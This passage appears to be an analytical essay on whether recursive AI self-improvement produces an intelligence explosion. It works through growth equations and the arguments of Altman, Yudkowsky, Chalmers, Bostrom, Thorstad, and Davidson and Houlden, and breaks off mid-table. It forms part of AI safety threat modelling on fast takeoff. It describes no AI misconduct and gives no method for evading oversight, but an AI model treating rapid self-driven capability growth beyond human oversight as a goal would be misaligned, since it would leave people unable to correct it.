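The best-known statement of logarithmic returns in AI comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *Three Observations* in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly the computing power used for training (training compute), along with data and the computing power used to run the model. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman treated this as good news, because spending more money keeps producing gains.

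One argument on LessWrong that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests. The share of a typical AI benchmark that is solved rises from about 10 per cent to 90 per cent when effective training compute increases roughly tenfold (effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware). The chance of answering a typical IQ test question correctly rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. Matching the two gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a stated range of 25 to 100. At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

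This calculation is fragile. Good data on IQ cover only scores from about 70 to 145, so an IQ of 1,000 may not mean anything. One reader also objected that designers make benchmarks to suit the abilities of current models, so the curves would have much the same shape however fast AI was improving.

Logarithmic returns also depend on measuring intelligence in IQ points. Going from 10 to 90 per cent correct raises the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If a tenfold increase in compute produces that improvement on a typical problem, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 3.75. Returns that are logarithmic in IQ points are then superlinear in odds, as they can be in chess.

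The choice of resource against which returns are measured also matters. Under a common rule for training language models, data should grow as the square root of compute, so a gain that takes ten times the compute takes only a little over three times the data. But data may be harder to get. Outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, getting more good data often requires new experiments.

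In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a narrower argument about raw training compute. They calculate that, for models trained to predict the next word in text from an unchanging source, the capability gained from additional compute shrinks substantially. They conclude that even a company whose computing power grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage. They assume the training task stays the same, so their result doesn't rule out better returns from changing what models learn to do.

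Some fitted curves grow more slowly than a logarithm. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many academic subjects. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of percentage points. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase eventually adds only one or two points, and each further one adds about 28 per cent as much as the one before. Accuracy levels off near 95 per cent. But no score can pass 100 per cent, so the levelling off may reflect the limits of the test rather than a limit on the models.

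### Thinking time

A finished model can also use more computing power on each problem. Suppose it drafts many plans independently and keeps the best one. If the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less than the one before, so the returns are slightly worse than logarithmic.

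A short proof extends this to many other distributions. Let *X* be the quality of a plan, *t* any positive number and *M*(*t*) the average value of e^(*tX*). The value of e^(*tX*) for the best of *n* plans can't exceed the sum of the values for all *n*, which is on average *nM*(*t*). It follows that

expected quality of the best plan ≤ (ln *n* + ln *M*(*t*)) / *t*.

If *M*(*t*) is finite for some *t*, the expected quality grows at most as the logarithm of *n*.

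The returns to drafting more plans grow faster than logarithmically if a few plans are enormously better than the rest and the system can recognise them. For example, the chance that a plan is worth more than *x* might fall as 1/*x*². The expected value of the best plan then grows as the square root of *n*, the number of plans, so drafting a hundred times as many makes the best one worth ten times as much on average. But when plans have positive value, the returns to picking the best can never be superlinear, because the best of *n* plans cannot be worth more than all *n* together.

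Thinking longer about a single plan may work better than drafting many, but the computation required also grows exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. If a planner has three options at every step, looking one step further triples the number of possibilities. Returns to computation are logarithmic if every extra step is worth about the same. Ignoring unpromising options might lower the factor from 3 to 1.5, which saves a great deal of computation, but the amount needed still grows exponentially with depth. Returns are better than logarithmic only if deeper steps are worth more than shallow ones or the planner can search without exponential growth.

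Measured returns vary with the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

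The curves also differed between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the gain from a larger budget depended on the ability to recognise a good answer. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they were not.

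More thinking can even reduce performance. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At 500 tokens per problem, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 per cent. Each further 500 tokens helped less, and beyond 12,000 tokens accuracy fell. Marginal returns there are negative, which none of the three claims about sublinear returns requires. The result applies to these models with fixed weights and information, whereas a system that has run out of useful things to think about could still run an experiment or train a successor.

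## Working out growth when intelligence is reinvested

When an AI system works on its own design, its capability determines how much effort goes into the next improvement, so finding out how fast it grows means solving an equation. The usual one is the earlier rule for yearly gains, with improvements arriving continuously:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*,

where d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which capability rises.

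To solve it, we work out how long each small gain takes. A system at capability *A* gains *kA*^*p* units a year, so a tiny gain d*A* takes d*A*/(*kA*^*p*) years. If capability starts at 1 and we add up these times until it reaches *A*, the total is

*t* = (*A*^(1−*p*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *p*)),

or *t* = (ln *A*)/*k* when *p* is exactly 1. Because capability starts at 1, *k* is also the starting growth rate. The table sets it to 100 per cent a year. (Growth compounds continuously, which is why exponential growth at this rate takes 0.69 years to double capability and not a full year.)

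| *p* | Years to 2 times the start | Years to 4 times | Years to 1,024 times | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | about 524,000 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1,023 | never |
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 2 | 62 | never |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 6.9 | never |
| 3/2 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.94 | year 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | year 1 |

We would learn little about *p* from watching a single doubling, because the first takes between six and eighteen months in every row. The differences grow with later doublings, each of which takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. When *p* is 1/2, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. When *p* is 3/2, the first four doublings take 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.21 years, and the total stays below two years however many we add, so capability passes every finite level by then.

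In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. Absolute growth accelerates whenever *p* is above 0, but relative growth accelerates only when *p* is above 1. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate rises with capability, therefore requires *p* above 1.

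Over a limited range, though, crossing that threshold changes little. Capability grows 1,024-fold in ten years if *p* is 0.9 and in five years if *p* is 1.1. Both are fast, even though only the second curve reaches a singularity, at year 10. The starting growth rate can matter more than the exponent. Thorstad points out that exponential growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. With *p* = 1/2 and a starting rate of 100 per cent a year, the same increase takes 61 years.

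The equation must stop describing the real system before capability becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such an equation can still be useful, because it may fit over a huge range of capabilities before it fails. With *p* at 3/2, capability passes 1,024 times its starting level only 23 days before the singularity, so an equation that broke down there would have been accurate for 97 per cent of the predicted time to the singularity. But a good fit so far doesn't show where the equation will fail. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

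The power law is itself an assumption. The yearly gain could instead be *A* ln *A*, for example if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. If growth again starts at 100 per cent a year, capability reaches 1,024 times its starting level in 2.07 years, almost as soon as with *p* = 3/2, but it never becomes infinite. Ord uses this case to show that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity, which is impossible under the power law for any fixed value of *p*.

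### When the system's own intelligence is the only effort

The hard intelligence hypothesis is about the cumulative-returns exponent *a*, so we need to know which *p* each *a* implies. Suppose capability is (total effort so far)^*a*, and the only effort comes from the system itself, in proportion to its capability. Then:

1. A system at capability *A* has already had *A*^(1/*a*) units of effort.
2. At that point, one more unit of effort adds *a* × *A*^(1−1/*a*) units of capability. (This is the slope of the curve.)
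3. Effort arrives at a rate proportional to *A*.
4. Multiplying the gain per unit of effort by the rate of effort makes d*A*/d*t* proportional to *A*^(2−1/*a*).

Hence

*p* = 2 − 1/*a*.

If returns are linear, *a* and *p* are both 1, and growth is exponential. If returns are sublinear, *a* is below 1 and 1/*a* is above 1, so *p* is below 1. Sublinear cumulative returns therefore always give slower than exponential growth in this set-up, however close to linear they are. This is the strongest result in favour of the conclusion DragonGod wanted to draw, and it needs no estimate of how hard intelligence is.

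This is still weaker than DragonGod's first post predicted. On the square-root curve, where *a* is 1/2, *p* is exactly 0, so the system gains the same amount every year. The yearly gain shrinks only if *a* is below 1/2. When *a* is between 1/2 and 1, returns are sublinear and the yearly gain keeps growing, but it becomes a smaller percentage of the total.

The proof also depends on the third step, which holds by definition for efficiency on a fixed stock of computers but is much less certain for intelligence. If doubling intelligence multiplied research effort by 2^*m*, the exponent *p* would be 1 + *m* − 1/*a*. The earlier example, with square-root returns and research output that rises as the cube of intelligence, has *a* = 1/2 and *m* = 3, so *p* is 2 and growth is explosive.

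Logarithmic returns don't correspond to any fixed *p*, because the curve keeps getting flatter. Suppose capability starts at 10 and rises by 1 whenever total effort doubles. If capability initially grows at 100 per cent a year and is all reinvested, the system takes 80 years to go from 10 to 20, then about 40 million more to reach 40. Without reinvestment, effort would be supplied at its initial rate throughout, and the first doubling would take 148 years. That doubling requires a 1,024-fold rise in total effort. Reinvestment can cut the time by at most half, because a system that is at most twice as capable supplies effort at most twice as fast. In the long run, capability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

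### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

A single exponent doesn't show why growth speeds up or slows down. The economist Charles Jones, in a 1995 model of technological progress, separated the amount of research from its difficulty:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when researchers work at the same time, because they repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. With λ at 0.7, twice as many researchers produce about 1.6 times as much progress.

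The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ*L*^λ*A*^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β, which is about 1.4 when β is 0.5 and 2 when β is 1.

With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − β. Since β is above 0, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which better technology had made possible. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. While that relationship held, *p* for population was about 2.

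AI could bring back this feedback without waiting for people to have children. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

*p* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The next table keeps λ at 0.7 and the starting growth rate at 100 per cent a year.

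| β | Research labour | *p* | Years to 2 times | Years to 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fixed | 0.5 | 0.83 | 62 |
| 0.5 | grows with efficiency | 1.2 | 0.65 | 3.75 (infinite at year 5) |
| 1 | fixed | 0 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 1 | grows with efficiency | 0.7 | 0.77 | 23 |

Ideas get harder to find in all four rows, yet growth accelerates in one. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.62. The greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.71 if β is 0.5, so growth ends up 15 per cent faster. If β is 1, the multiplier is 0.5 and growth ends up 19 per cent slower. Even then, feedback cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from 1,023 years to 23.

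Economists often combine the two exponents into one number. Suppose research labour grows exponentially. Technology then settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of labour, because only at that rate does the extra labour exactly offset the harder ideas. Each doubling of research input therefore brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the return to research,

*r* = λ/β,

and it is 1.4 when β is 0.5 and 0.7 when β is 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the growth exponent, which is a different number.) In terms of *r*,

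*p* = 1 + λ(1 − 1/*r*),

so *p* is above 1 whenever *r* is. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work, λ is 1, *r* equals the cumulative-returns exponent *a*, and the formula becomes *p* = 2 − 1/*a* again.

Ideas get harder to find if β is above 0, but cumulative returns on research are sublinear only if *r* is below 1, which requires β to be larger than λ. Evidence that each improvement takes more work than the last supports the claim that β is above 0, but doesn't show whether β is larger than λ. That requires an estimate of *r*, which researchers have tried to get from data on past progress.

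### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

These formulas make it possible to compare arguments that use quite different terms. Yudkowsky asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment in terms of a multiplication factor *k*, which is roughly the number of further units of capability that each newly gained unit produces in the next round. This is different from the *k* in the growth equation.

If this factor is constant and below 1, each gain is smaller than the last by the same proportion, and capability approaches a ceiling. No value of *p* produces a ceiling, because every power law eventually passes any level. If the factor is exactly 1, each round adds the same amount, so with rounds of equal length growth is linear and *p* is 0. Any constant factor above 1 leads to exponential growth, and *p* is 1. The factor is around 2.3 in a nuclear explosion, far higher than in the Chicago pile, but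 the number of neutrons grows exponentially in both. A large return in Yudkowsky's sense therefore means rapid growth, but not necessarily a *p* above 1. *p* is above 1 only if the factor keeps rising as the system improves.

The argument for a fizzle leads to a milder conclusion if the system works continuously rather than only once. Suppose its yearly gain is the natural logarithm of its capability. Starting at 1,000 units, it gains 6.9 in the first year and takes 137 years to double. Without reinvestment, doubling would take 145 years. Growth is nearly linear, with *p* close to 0, so reinvestment speeds it up only slightly, but progress doesn't stop.

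Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument for an explosion was that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. That counts against steeply logarithmic returns, but it doesn't establish that *p* is above 1. On a square-root curve, two equal steps in capability, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, take 3 and 5 units of effort. The second step takes less than ten times as long as the first, yet a system that reinvested its intelligence on this curve would grow only linearly.

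### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's argument as a series of premises: people will build human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and superintelligence will come soon after that. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step to superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, which he stated in terms of the ability to design intelligent systems.

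If every 10 per cent increase in intelligence allows the next system to be another 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence grows by a constant percentage per generation. If generations are equally long, *p* is 1. Intelligence takes 73 generations to grow a thousandfold.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains can have a limit, so a better machine at every step doesn't guarantee superintelligence. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain, δ, that every generation achieves. This rules out shrinking gains only by assumption, and somebody still has to show that the assumption is true. A constant gain per generation, which gives a *p* of 0 if generations are equally long, is enough to reach any level eventually, but it may be far too slow. A system that starts at 100 units and gains 10 per generation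 needs 9,990 generations for a thousandfold increase. Chalmers expected superintelligence within decades of AI that surpasses humans, so he needs large gains, short generations or a higher *p*.

He also described a "speed explosion", in which AI researchers design faster processors, then run on them to design the next ones sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the researchers' own working time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The growth rate is proportional to speed, so *p* is 2. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as independent but noted that they would work well together. In his example, each generation is twice as fast as its parent and 10 per cent more intelligent. If this is treated as continuous growth in intelligence alone, *p* is about 8.3, an extreme value that comes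 almost entirely from the assumption about speed.

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they could design, since Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. If so, *p* was above 1 at that moment. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what happens over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. Both objections to the example seem right to me, but a local measurement of diminishing returns has the same weakness. Ord argues that neither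 kind of observation can settle what happens further up the curve unless we assume its shape.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

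Suppose optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is also proportional to *I*, so *p* is 1. As Thorstad explains, Bostrom got faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I* divided by 1/*I*, which is *I*², so *p* is 2. In Jones's equation this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that nobody duplicates work and ideas never get harder to find.

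In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside designers supply a constant amount of effort, equal to what the system supplies at the start.

Bostrom drew his assumption of falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. If capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, then each unit of improvement must have become easier in proportion to the capacity already reached. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending much more on research.

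That conclusion holds for the effort per doubling, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over this period, while research effort doubled about four times. Each added transistor therefore took far less effort at the end than at the start. In Jones's terms, β is about a fifth of λ. If λ is 1, correcting Bostrom's assumption for the extra effort lowers *p* from 2 to about 1.8. This calculation leaves out factories and other capital needed to make chips.

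Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence may not grow in proportion to hardware, is stronger. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If AI systems' research output rises as slowly as these scores, the feedback is weak even when hardware improves quickly, but it is much stronger if output rises with the number of systems the hardware can run.

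### Diminishing research returns and the replies

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Like Cotton-Barratt, he cites American drug approvals, which fell from over forty per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

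All of this supports a β above 0, but growth slows only if β is larger than λ, because research labour compounds too. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, after ten doublings of efficiency, the greater difficulty of finding ideas has cut the growth rate by a factor of 32, but the extra labour has raised it by a factor of 128, so growth is four times as fast as at the start. If β is 1 instead, the difficulty cuts the rate by a factor of 1,024, and growth is an eighth as fast as at the start. The doublings therefore don't necessarily slow down just because each takes more work than the last.

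Thorstad's paper doesn't depend on that inference. Diminishing research productivity is one of five reasons he gives for doubting the singularity hypothesis, by which he means sustained accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He asks those who expect such growth to provide strong evidence for it. Showing that *p* could be above 1 isn't strong evidence, since it could also be below 1.

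Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author address the challenge in a paper announced in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They support the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

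One reader of the announcement objected to the assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. The reader argued that doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good, and that a second copy of a system brings no new training or background. The co-author replied that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel. If a company could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava, the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas. A company that keeps hiring from a fixed pool, by contrast, has to accept weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava might be worth as much as the same number of new engineers, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots.

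Part of this disagreement is about λ, which already allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and it may be lower for identical copies than for people. The rest is about how much useful labour a gain in efficiency provides. If labour grows as *A*^γ instead of in proportion to *A*, the exponent becomes

*p* = 1 + γλ − β.

With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, growth accelerates if γ is above 0.71, which means each doubling of efficiency has to provide at least 64 per cent more research labour.

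## How progress can be fast even when returns are sublinear

In the growth equation, the exponent *p* determines how the growth rate changes as capability rises, and the constant *k* sets how fast capability is growing now. The hard intelligence hypothesis restricts *p* but not *k*, so progress can be fast even while it slows. A car braking from 200 kilometres an hour still covers far more ground in the next second than one accelerating from 20. Even if intelligence is hard to improve, we need to know both *p* and *k* to conclude that progress will be slow.

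Suppose *p* is 1/2 and capability is growing at 100 per cent a year. AI systems then take over the research and increase effort tenfold. If ten times the effort brings ten times the progress, *k* rises tenfold while *p* stays at 1/2.

| Capability (start = 1) | Years at the old level of effort | Years at ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 18 | 1.8 |
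| 1,024 | 62 | 6.2 |

Improvement is as hard after the jump as before it. Each doubling of capability still takes 41 per cent longer than the last. The first takes a month and the tenth takes almost two years, but the system reaches 16 times its starting capability in about seven months. The jump is smaller if researchers repeat some of each other's work. With λ at 0.7, ten times the effort makes progress only five times as fast, and the same 16-fold gain takes a little over a year.

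*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of change a linear speed-up. If capability would have followed the curve *A*(*t*) with people doing the research, it now follows *A*(10*t*). The curve keeps its shape, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. A company three months behind the leader would trail by as much capability as one thirty months behind does at the old pace. Ord expects this wider gap to favour a single winner, and he doubts that safety research and public deliberation would speed up to match. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

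In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which AI systems have just taken over all AI research, hardware stays fixed, and software doubles in the first month. A doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies. The return to research, *r*, is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call this path a fizzle, but it still improves software about 30-fold in ten months. They compare this, very roughly, with what the leading systems now gain in a year from better software and more hardware together.

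### Where a jump in effort could come from

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same computers can run many copies. Forethought estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the work might need a lot of computation to do it. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do only as much as a few thousand experts.

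Each copy may also think faster than a person, and it can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as the 40 a human researcher might work.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much such advantages would speed up research. They imagine an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking to apply to research. In their simple economic model, the pace of progress grows only as the square root of the amount of thinking, because the AI systems still share a fixed number of computers for their experiments.

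Extra speed is worth more than extra copies in this model. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Researchers get in each other's way, so Davidson and Houlden count 30 times as many of them as 30^0.6, or about 7.7, times as much useful labour, which multiplies the pace by the square root of 7.7, or 2.8. Together, the two changes make the pace about 15 times as fast. In the model, the pace would be 30 times as fast if the whole 900-fold increase came from faster thinking, and 7.7 times as fast if it all came from more copies.

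Davidson and Houlden got estimates of the same order from other methods. They asked five AI researchers directly how much AI progress would accelerate, and the answers ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert that average into a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When the researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up one by one, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was a factor of 28. These are informed guesses, since nobody has yet run a laboratory of this kind. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They kept their estimate low partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before AI can fully replace researchers.

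### Simulating the burst

They then simulated what would happen after the jump, with the company's computing power held constant. Each run draws its values at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible further gain in efficiency, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
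| Doublings of the pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the simulation, *r* falls to zero as software approaches its limit, so even a run that begins by accelerating eventually slows down.

The results are measured in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years do. At least three years of progress happen within four months in 41 per cent of runs, and at least ten in 12 per cent. For comparison, about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from the reasoning model o3.

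About 40 per cent of the runs start with *r* below 1. If *r* is 0.6, the other values are at their medians and we ignore the limit on software, then under the simulation's rule software doubles about 13 times in the first year, 4 times in the second and 3 times in the third. Davidson and Houlden take the recent pace to be 4 doublings a year, so after roughly a year progress is back to that pace and still slowing. In the first year, software advances as far as it would in a little over three years at the recent pace. Because software accounts for only half of recent progress, this equals about 1.6 years of AI progress overall, well short of the three-year mark.

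A larger initial speed-up can make up for poor returns. With *r* at 0.9 and a 16-fold initial speed-up, the same calculation gives almost five years of overall progress in the first year, even though the pace falls throughout. With *r* at 1.1 and a twofold speed-up, the pace rises, but the first year yields only about one year of progress. Whether *r* is above 1 therefore doesn't determine by itself which run makes more progress in the first year.

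The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between runs. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted". The weakest input is the distance to the limits of software, which rests on guesses about how much more efficient learning could become than it is in the human brain, for instance 3 to 100 times from dropping the brain's physical constraints. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty about this distance was much wider than the simulated range, which would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely. The distance matters most when returns are good. A run with *r* at 0.6 loses its extra speed long before it nears any limit in the range, so moving the limit further away hardly changes it.

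### From human level to superhuman

In his first post, DragonGod predicted that going from human-level to superhuman AI would take longer than going from nearly human to human-level. Suppose capability is the square root of total effort, a nearly human system scores 80, and a human-level system scores 100. Getting from 80 to 100 takes 3,600 units of effort, and getting from 100 to 120 takes 4,400. If laboratories put in a constant 1,200 units a year, the first 20 points take three years and the next 20 take three years and eight months, as DragonGod predicted.

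If effort rises tenfold when the system reaches 100, the step to 120 takes less than four and a half months. Going from 100 to 200, twice human level, requires 30,000 units and takes two and a half years, which is less time than the system took to cover the last 20 points before human level. At the old rate of effort, it would have taken 25 years.

DragonGod's conclusion holds only if effort stays constant across both periods, or at least grows by less than the difficulty does. Holding effort constant is a sensible way to measure how hard intelligence is to improve, but a laboratory has no reason to limit its effort that way. Effort is also most likely to jump when AI reaches human level, because AI systems can then do the researchers' jobs.

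The conclusion is safer if returns are much worse than a square root. Suppose total effort must double for every five points. Going from 100 to 120 then takes 16 times as much effort as going from 80 to 100, so even with a tenfold jump in the rate of effort, the second step takes 1.6 times as long as the first.

A defender of the post could also reply that there won't be a sudden jump, because AI systems will take over research gradually and the extra effort will already speed up progress before they reach human level. If effort grows by the same factor before that point as after it, the comparison again depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which AI initially adds 10 per cent to the pace of software progress and its contribution grows over five years to the full speed-up. At least three years of progress still fit into one year in 59 per cent of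 these runs, and at least ten years in 32 per cent. But this version starts earlier, with a median *r* of 1.7 and a limit a thousand times further away, and they think these more favourable values probably explain the higher figures. The result shows that a burst of progress can still happen under gradual automation when returns are good, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when they are sublinear.

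### How long a burst lasts

A better argument for slow progress is that a company can replace its human researchers only once. After that, any additional research effort has to come from better software, which is already part of the feedback loop, or from more computers. If *p* is below 1, each gain in capability lowers the growth rate, until it is no higher than it was before the company replaced its researchers.

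How much a system gains by then depends heavily on the exponent. If growth is 100 per cent a year before the jump and effort rises tenfold without any duplication, the burst looks like this:

| *p* | Gain in capability before growth falls back to 100% a year | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 billion-fold | 9 years |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 1.8 years |
| 0 | 10-fold | 11 months |
| −1 | 3.2-fold | 5 months |

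If the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its capability, returns to total effort are sublinear in all four rows. In the first row, this hardly constrains progress, and the system would probably reach some other limit before the exponent slowed it down. In the last row, a tenfold increase in effort only about triples capability. The fitted example with *r* at 0.6 has a growth exponent of 0.8, which places it between the first two rows.

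Logarithmic returns slow progress even more. On the earlier logarithmic curve, ten times the effort cuts the first doubling from 80 years to 8, but the second still takes about 4 million years. If returns are that poor, it is fair to infer from the difficulty of improving AI that progress will be slow.

The gain remains after the burst fades. If *p* is 1/2, the system that had the jump is close to 100 times as capable as one that never had it, at any date far enough in the future. Their growth rates are nearly equal by then, so comparing only those rates would miss the difference.

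AI systems can also grow in number and speed, not only in capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* pointed out that even if intelligence has diminishing returns, AI can use a huge stock of hardware, with processors far faster than brains. Intelligence might then explode in "pervasiveness and power" even if it doesn't explode through self-improvement. Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress at recent rates might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. That would be 4,000 times as much thinking, without counting any gain in its quality. Hard intelligence would limit the gain in quality, but a company that could run 30 million capable researchers would have an enormous workforce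 even if none of them was much cleverer than the best people.

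## Counting every feedback loop and bottleneck

In his first post, DragonGod claimed that if every resource brings sublinear returns, a fast takeoff is infeasible by any route. The growth calculations so far have mostly varied one resource, research effort. A laboratory can also buy more computers and collect more data. Resources that each bring sublinear returns alone may bring superlinear returns when they increase together.

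Suppose capability is labour^0.6 × compute^0.6.

| Labour | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 |

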